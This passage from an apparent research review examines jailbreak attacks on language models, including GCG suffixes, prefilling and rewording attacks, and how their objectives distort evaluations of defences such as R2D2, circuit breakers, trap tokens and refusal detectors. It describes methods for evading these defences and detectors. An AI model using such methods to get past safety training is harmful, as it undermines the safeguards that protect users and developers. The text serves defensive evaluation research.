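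*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. GCG caused almost no loss on any model. This fits the idea that a suffix affects whether a model answers much more than how well it answers, though the tests used multiple-choice science questions. It also suggests that a better objective could do little to improve the quality of GCG's answers, since the attack already leaves the model's abilities nearly intact.

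*ECHO* makes the opposite case. In one test on Llama-2-7B, it kept the search method but replaced the prefix probability with a score for the harmfulness of the reply. The average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.25 to 0.79. An average of 0.79 requires most replies to be harmful, but 0.25 could come from nearly all replies being vague, or from a quarter being fully harmful and the rest refusals. In the second case, the gain would come from fewer refusals.

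The search in that test also used the harmfulness score to choose which reply to keep from up to 1,000 per request, so part of the gain may come from picking the best of many replies. The prefix version did not have this advantage, because its score does not depend on what the model wrote.

AdvPrefix provides better evidence that an objective can change the answers, because its gain on Llama-3 came mostly from what followed the opening. This doesn't contradict Beyer and colleagues, who tracked the replies as a search progressed towards a fixed objective and did not test fitted openings. A different opening can greatly change the answer that follows, even where more steps towards the same opening may change it little.

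## What the objective means for testing defences

Researchers usually test a defence by running the same attack on a model with and without the defence and comparing the success rates. If the attack aims for the affirmative prefix, this comparison can make the defence look much stronger than it is.

Suppose a developer trains the origami chatbot never to write "Sure, here is". GCG searches for a suffix that minimises the loss on that target, so it would fail and the ASR would be close to zero, even if another suffix could make the chatbot open with "Start with a square sheet" and explain the rest. A chatbot that refused under every possible suffix would get the same result.

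Beyer and colleagues, like Geisler and colleagues, expect defences to prioritise blocking the affirmative opening that most published attacks aim for. This can happen without developers intending it, because blocking that opening improves the results of most published tests.

### R2D2: training against GCG

R2D2 is a seven-billion-parameter model trained directly against GCG. Its training repeatedly ran a few steps of the search on the current version of the model, then adjusted the weights so that the resulting suffixes made the affirmative prefix less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. The training therefore raises the same target loss that GCG minimises.

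Two sets of tests show how narrow the resulting protection was. Lian and colleagues ran one, and the other comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which compared R2D2 with a different defence. The table gives attack success rates in percent. TAP and PAIR both reword the request.

| Attack on R2D2 | Lian and colleagues | *Circuit Breakers* |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 10.5 | 7.8 |
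| Plain request | 24.5 | 16.5 |
| PAIR | 62.3 | 59.9 |
| TAP | 77.3 | 68.7 |
| Prefilling | – | 46.9 |

In both tests, GCG did worse than sending the request with no suffix. A good search for harmful replies should do at least as well, because it could always use a suffix that changes almost nothing. R2D2's training probably taught it to refuse requests containing the kind of text GCG produces. A tester who ran only GCG would have underestimated how often R2D2 answers ordinary harmful requests.

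TAP differs from GCG in more than its objective, so the gap between 10.5% and 77% does not measure the effect of the target alone. But suffixes can work on R2D2 too, since Lian and colleagues' own attack succeeded 42% of the time.

### Training a model to recover

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tried to fix the weakness that makes affirmative prefixes work. They argue that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. In one test, a version of Llama-2-7B with no safety training gave harmful replies to 69% of harmful requests, but to only 2% when they prefilled its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore appear safe if it has learned little more than how to begin a refusal.

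Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its opening, which an affirmative-prefix attack tries to raise again. Ordinary training rarely changes how likely the rest of the answer is once it has begun. People who write example replies don't start to comply and then refuse mid-sentence, and reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies, which by that stage nearly always begin with a refusal.

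Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 of the missing examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learns to refuse immediately. Otherwise, it receives between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learns to refuse from there. For the origami chatbot, an example might read "Take a square sheet and fold I can't help with origami". The training also includes ordinary requests with the original model's answers, to keep the model useful.

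The table shows success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varying the sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks but only halved GCG's success on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. A GCG suffix can affect the rest of the response as well as its opening. If GCG worked only by forcing an opening, its success rate should have fallen about as much as that of prefilling.

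Beyer and colleagues tested this retrained model when they compared the prefix and entropy objectives. After 250 steps of GCG, the success rate with one reply per request was 4% for the prefix objective and 1% for the entropy objective. With 50 replies per request, the rates were 52% and 55%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to recover only from a certain kind of compliant answer, and that the entropy objective leads to other kinds.

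Their results give little support to this explanation. The familiar prefix succeeded on only three fewer requests in 100 than the entropy objective, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of replies mattered far more than the objective. Repeated sampling was not enough on its own, though, because after only five search steps, neither objective succeeded on more than 5% of requests within 50 replies. Qi and colleagues had tested suffixes and varied sampling as separate attacks, and the weakness became obvious when Beyer and colleagues combined them.

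More recent training affects tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Its staged method suppressed tokens between the 20th and 100th 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. It also improved resistance to prefilling, but the results for recovery training suggest that resistance to suffixes should be tested separately.

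### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers act on the model's activations, not on the wording of its replies. The training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and combines two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of new and original activations), on harmful answers

retain loss = distance between new and original activations, on ordinary text

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The rerouting loss therefore makes the model process harmful answers differently than before, which tends to produce a refusal or incoherent text. The training examples often contain only the harmful answer, without the request, so that the defence responds to harmful content however the attacker obtained it.

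In the original tests on Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and prefilling's from 84.9% to 3.3%. Prefilling supplies the compliant opening directly, so its low success rate suggests that an attack optimised to produce such an opening might rarely have succeeded against this defence, even with a perfect search.

Geisler and colleagues attacked the same defence with several objectives, always using GCG as the search method.

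| Objective | Llama 3 8B (%) | With circuit breakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prefix | 35 | 2 |
| AdvPrefix opening | 70 | 14 |
| Judge-based, starting from the usual prefix | 73 | 23 |
| Judge-based, starting from earlier successes | – | 50 (on a subset) |

The defence appears to stop 94% of otherwise successful attacks when they use the usual prefix, but it stops 68% when they use the judge-based objective. Circuit breakers reduced attack success under every objective, so they do provide protection, but the prefix test exaggerated how much. A better opening closed almost the whole gap between the usual prefix and the judge-based objective on the undefended model, but only part of it on the defended one. This would be expected of a defence that responds to the content of the reply.

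The 50% figure covers only requests on which the attack had already worked against the undefended model, because Geisler and colleagues started this search from the harmful replies obtained there. Their abstract compares it with the 2% for the usual prefix, which covers all 200 requests. If the subset was the 73% of requests in the table, half of it is about 37% of the full set. The researchers also note that the defended model often began to stutter late in its replies, so some of the answers the judge accepted may have been of limited use.

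Huang and colleagues' refusal penalty reached 25%, but the entropy objective did worse than the usual affirmative prefix, so a newer objective is not always a stronger test.

Other parts of a test besides the objective can also be too weak. The original evaluation included an attack that directly adjusts the numbers representing the input tokens, which succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple changes to that kind of attack and reached 100%. No user could type such an input, and Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that the result may not carry over to ordinary attacks, but it contradicts the original claim of robustness to attacks of this kind.

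### The defenders' case

Some defence researchers use the prefix loss deliberately. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, call it an "analytical surrogate" and do not claim that every attacker minimises it. They argue that all jailbreaks, however people find them, exploit inputs that make harmful completions likely. Developers can use the loss to measure and change how the model responds to such inputs.

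Snare chooses 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tunes the model so that adding a trap token to a suffix lowers the target loss, which draws the search towards the traps. The training also keeps the loss for trapped suffixes above a minimum, so they shouldn't lead to harmful answers. If an attack succeeds anyway, its suffix may contain enough trap tokens for a filter to recognise it.

Across five attacks on three models, the average success rate fell from 53% to 1%, but the 1% leaves out successful attacks that the filter could trace. Counting those, 124 of 1,500 attacks succeeded, or 8.3%. On the same count, GCG's success rate fell from 35% to 3%, while that of an attack labelled Transfer fell only from 69% to 30%. Transfer appears to be Yang and colleagues' attack, which drops unnecessary constraints from the target. If so, an attack with a looser objective succeeded against the defended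 models ten times as often as GCG with the standard one. The filter traced all 91 of Transfer's successes, but only 18 of the 33 from the other four attacks.

The best evidence for Du and colleagues' argument comes from attacks that don't optimise suffixes. Snare reduced the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 38% to 4%, and of PAIR from 17% to 6%, so the training evidently did more than block one opening.

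Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the trap tokens and avoided them, and gave GCG up to 4,000 steps. No attack succeeded. But all of these tests used GCG with one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and so used the same kind of target loss that Snare had trained against. None tested an attacker who avoided the traps and also used a looser or judge-based objective.

#### Detecting refusal inside the model

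Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, instead try to detect attacks from the model's activations. They copied activations from harmful requests into matching harmless ones to see where this would trigger a refusal. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, just after the harmful word, and weaker at the end of the prompt. In these models, the activations for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. A suffix can therefore suppress refusal at the end of the prompt but can't change the activations for the request before it.

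Their detector looks for this earlier signal. They trained it without jailbreak prompts and set its threshold to flag 10% of a set of harmless prompts, many of which sound harmful. It caught 85% to 97% of GCG attacks on three models.

Hu and colleagues then optimised suffixes to lower the detector's score, and it still caught 84.3%. Suffixes that evaded it often destroyed the meaning of the request. For example, one request about financial markets turned into a meaningless question about a programming tool. Only 7% of the attacks succeeded. They conclude that an attacker can't remove the refusal signal without removing the harmful meaning.

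That conclusion goes further than the test supports, because Hu and colleagues set the attack to favour evasion over success, which would itself make meaningless prompts more likely. A different balance might have kept more of the requests intact. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites earlier attacks that got past leading activation-based defences by optimising for a harmful reply and harmless-looking activations at the same time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector depends on the model recognising the harmful intent.

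A detector's results on one type of model may not carry over to another. Bosco and Srinivasan optimised suffixes against a defence that detects harmful prompts and then strengthens the refusal direction. On Falcon-Mamba, which passes information between tokens without the attention mechanism most chatbots use, the detector flagged all 100 attacks and the attack success rate fell from 15% to 1%. The same kind of attack weakened the detector on a standard model.

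### What a robustness test should report

A sound test should use several objectives with the same search method, because one can fail where another succeeds. It should include at least an opening fitted to the model and an objective based on the content of the reply. An attack that rewords the request adds a useful check, and the plain request is an essential baseline, as R2D2 shows. To combine the results, a tester can calculate:

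combined ASR = share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds

If one attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests and another on 25, the combined rate could be from 25% to 45%, depending on how many requests both attacks succeed on. Each extra attack also produces more replies that the judge could mistake for harmful ones, so people should check some of the successes that only one attack found.

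The attack must also adapt to the defence. Testers should report what the attacker knew and, if the defence includes a detector, try more than one balance between evading it and getting a harmful reply. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compare testing defences to computer security, where experts tailor attacks to each target. They find that people often still outperform automated attacks, and urge researchers to release defences in a form others can easily try.

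The judge needs to be checked as carefully as the attack. Bosco and Srinivasan, for example, scored replies with four judges from three model families, had two people check the main judge, and gave confidence intervals. On Mistral-7B, their defence reduced GCG's success rate from 41% to 18% according to one judge and from 16% to 5% according to another. The improvement was large under both judges, although the measured success rates differed. Confidence intervals also matter when no attack succeeds, since zero successes in 100 tests are compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

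When testers draw several replies, they should report how many and how they combined the scores. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) distinguishes two measures for m replies with judge scores R₁ to Rₘ:

strength = (R₁ + … + Rₘ) / m

success = the highest of R₁, …, Rₘ

If a suffix produces one full answer and nine refusals, its strength is 0.1 and its success is 1. Strength measures what a user can expect from one try, and success measures what they can get by trying repeatedly.

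Finally, a success rate depends on how much computation the attacker used. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose reporting risk as a function of compute, which distinguishes possible attacks from feasible ones. If a defence only slowed the search, the results would show success rising later, whereas a test with one fixed budget could make the defence appear to prevent the attack.
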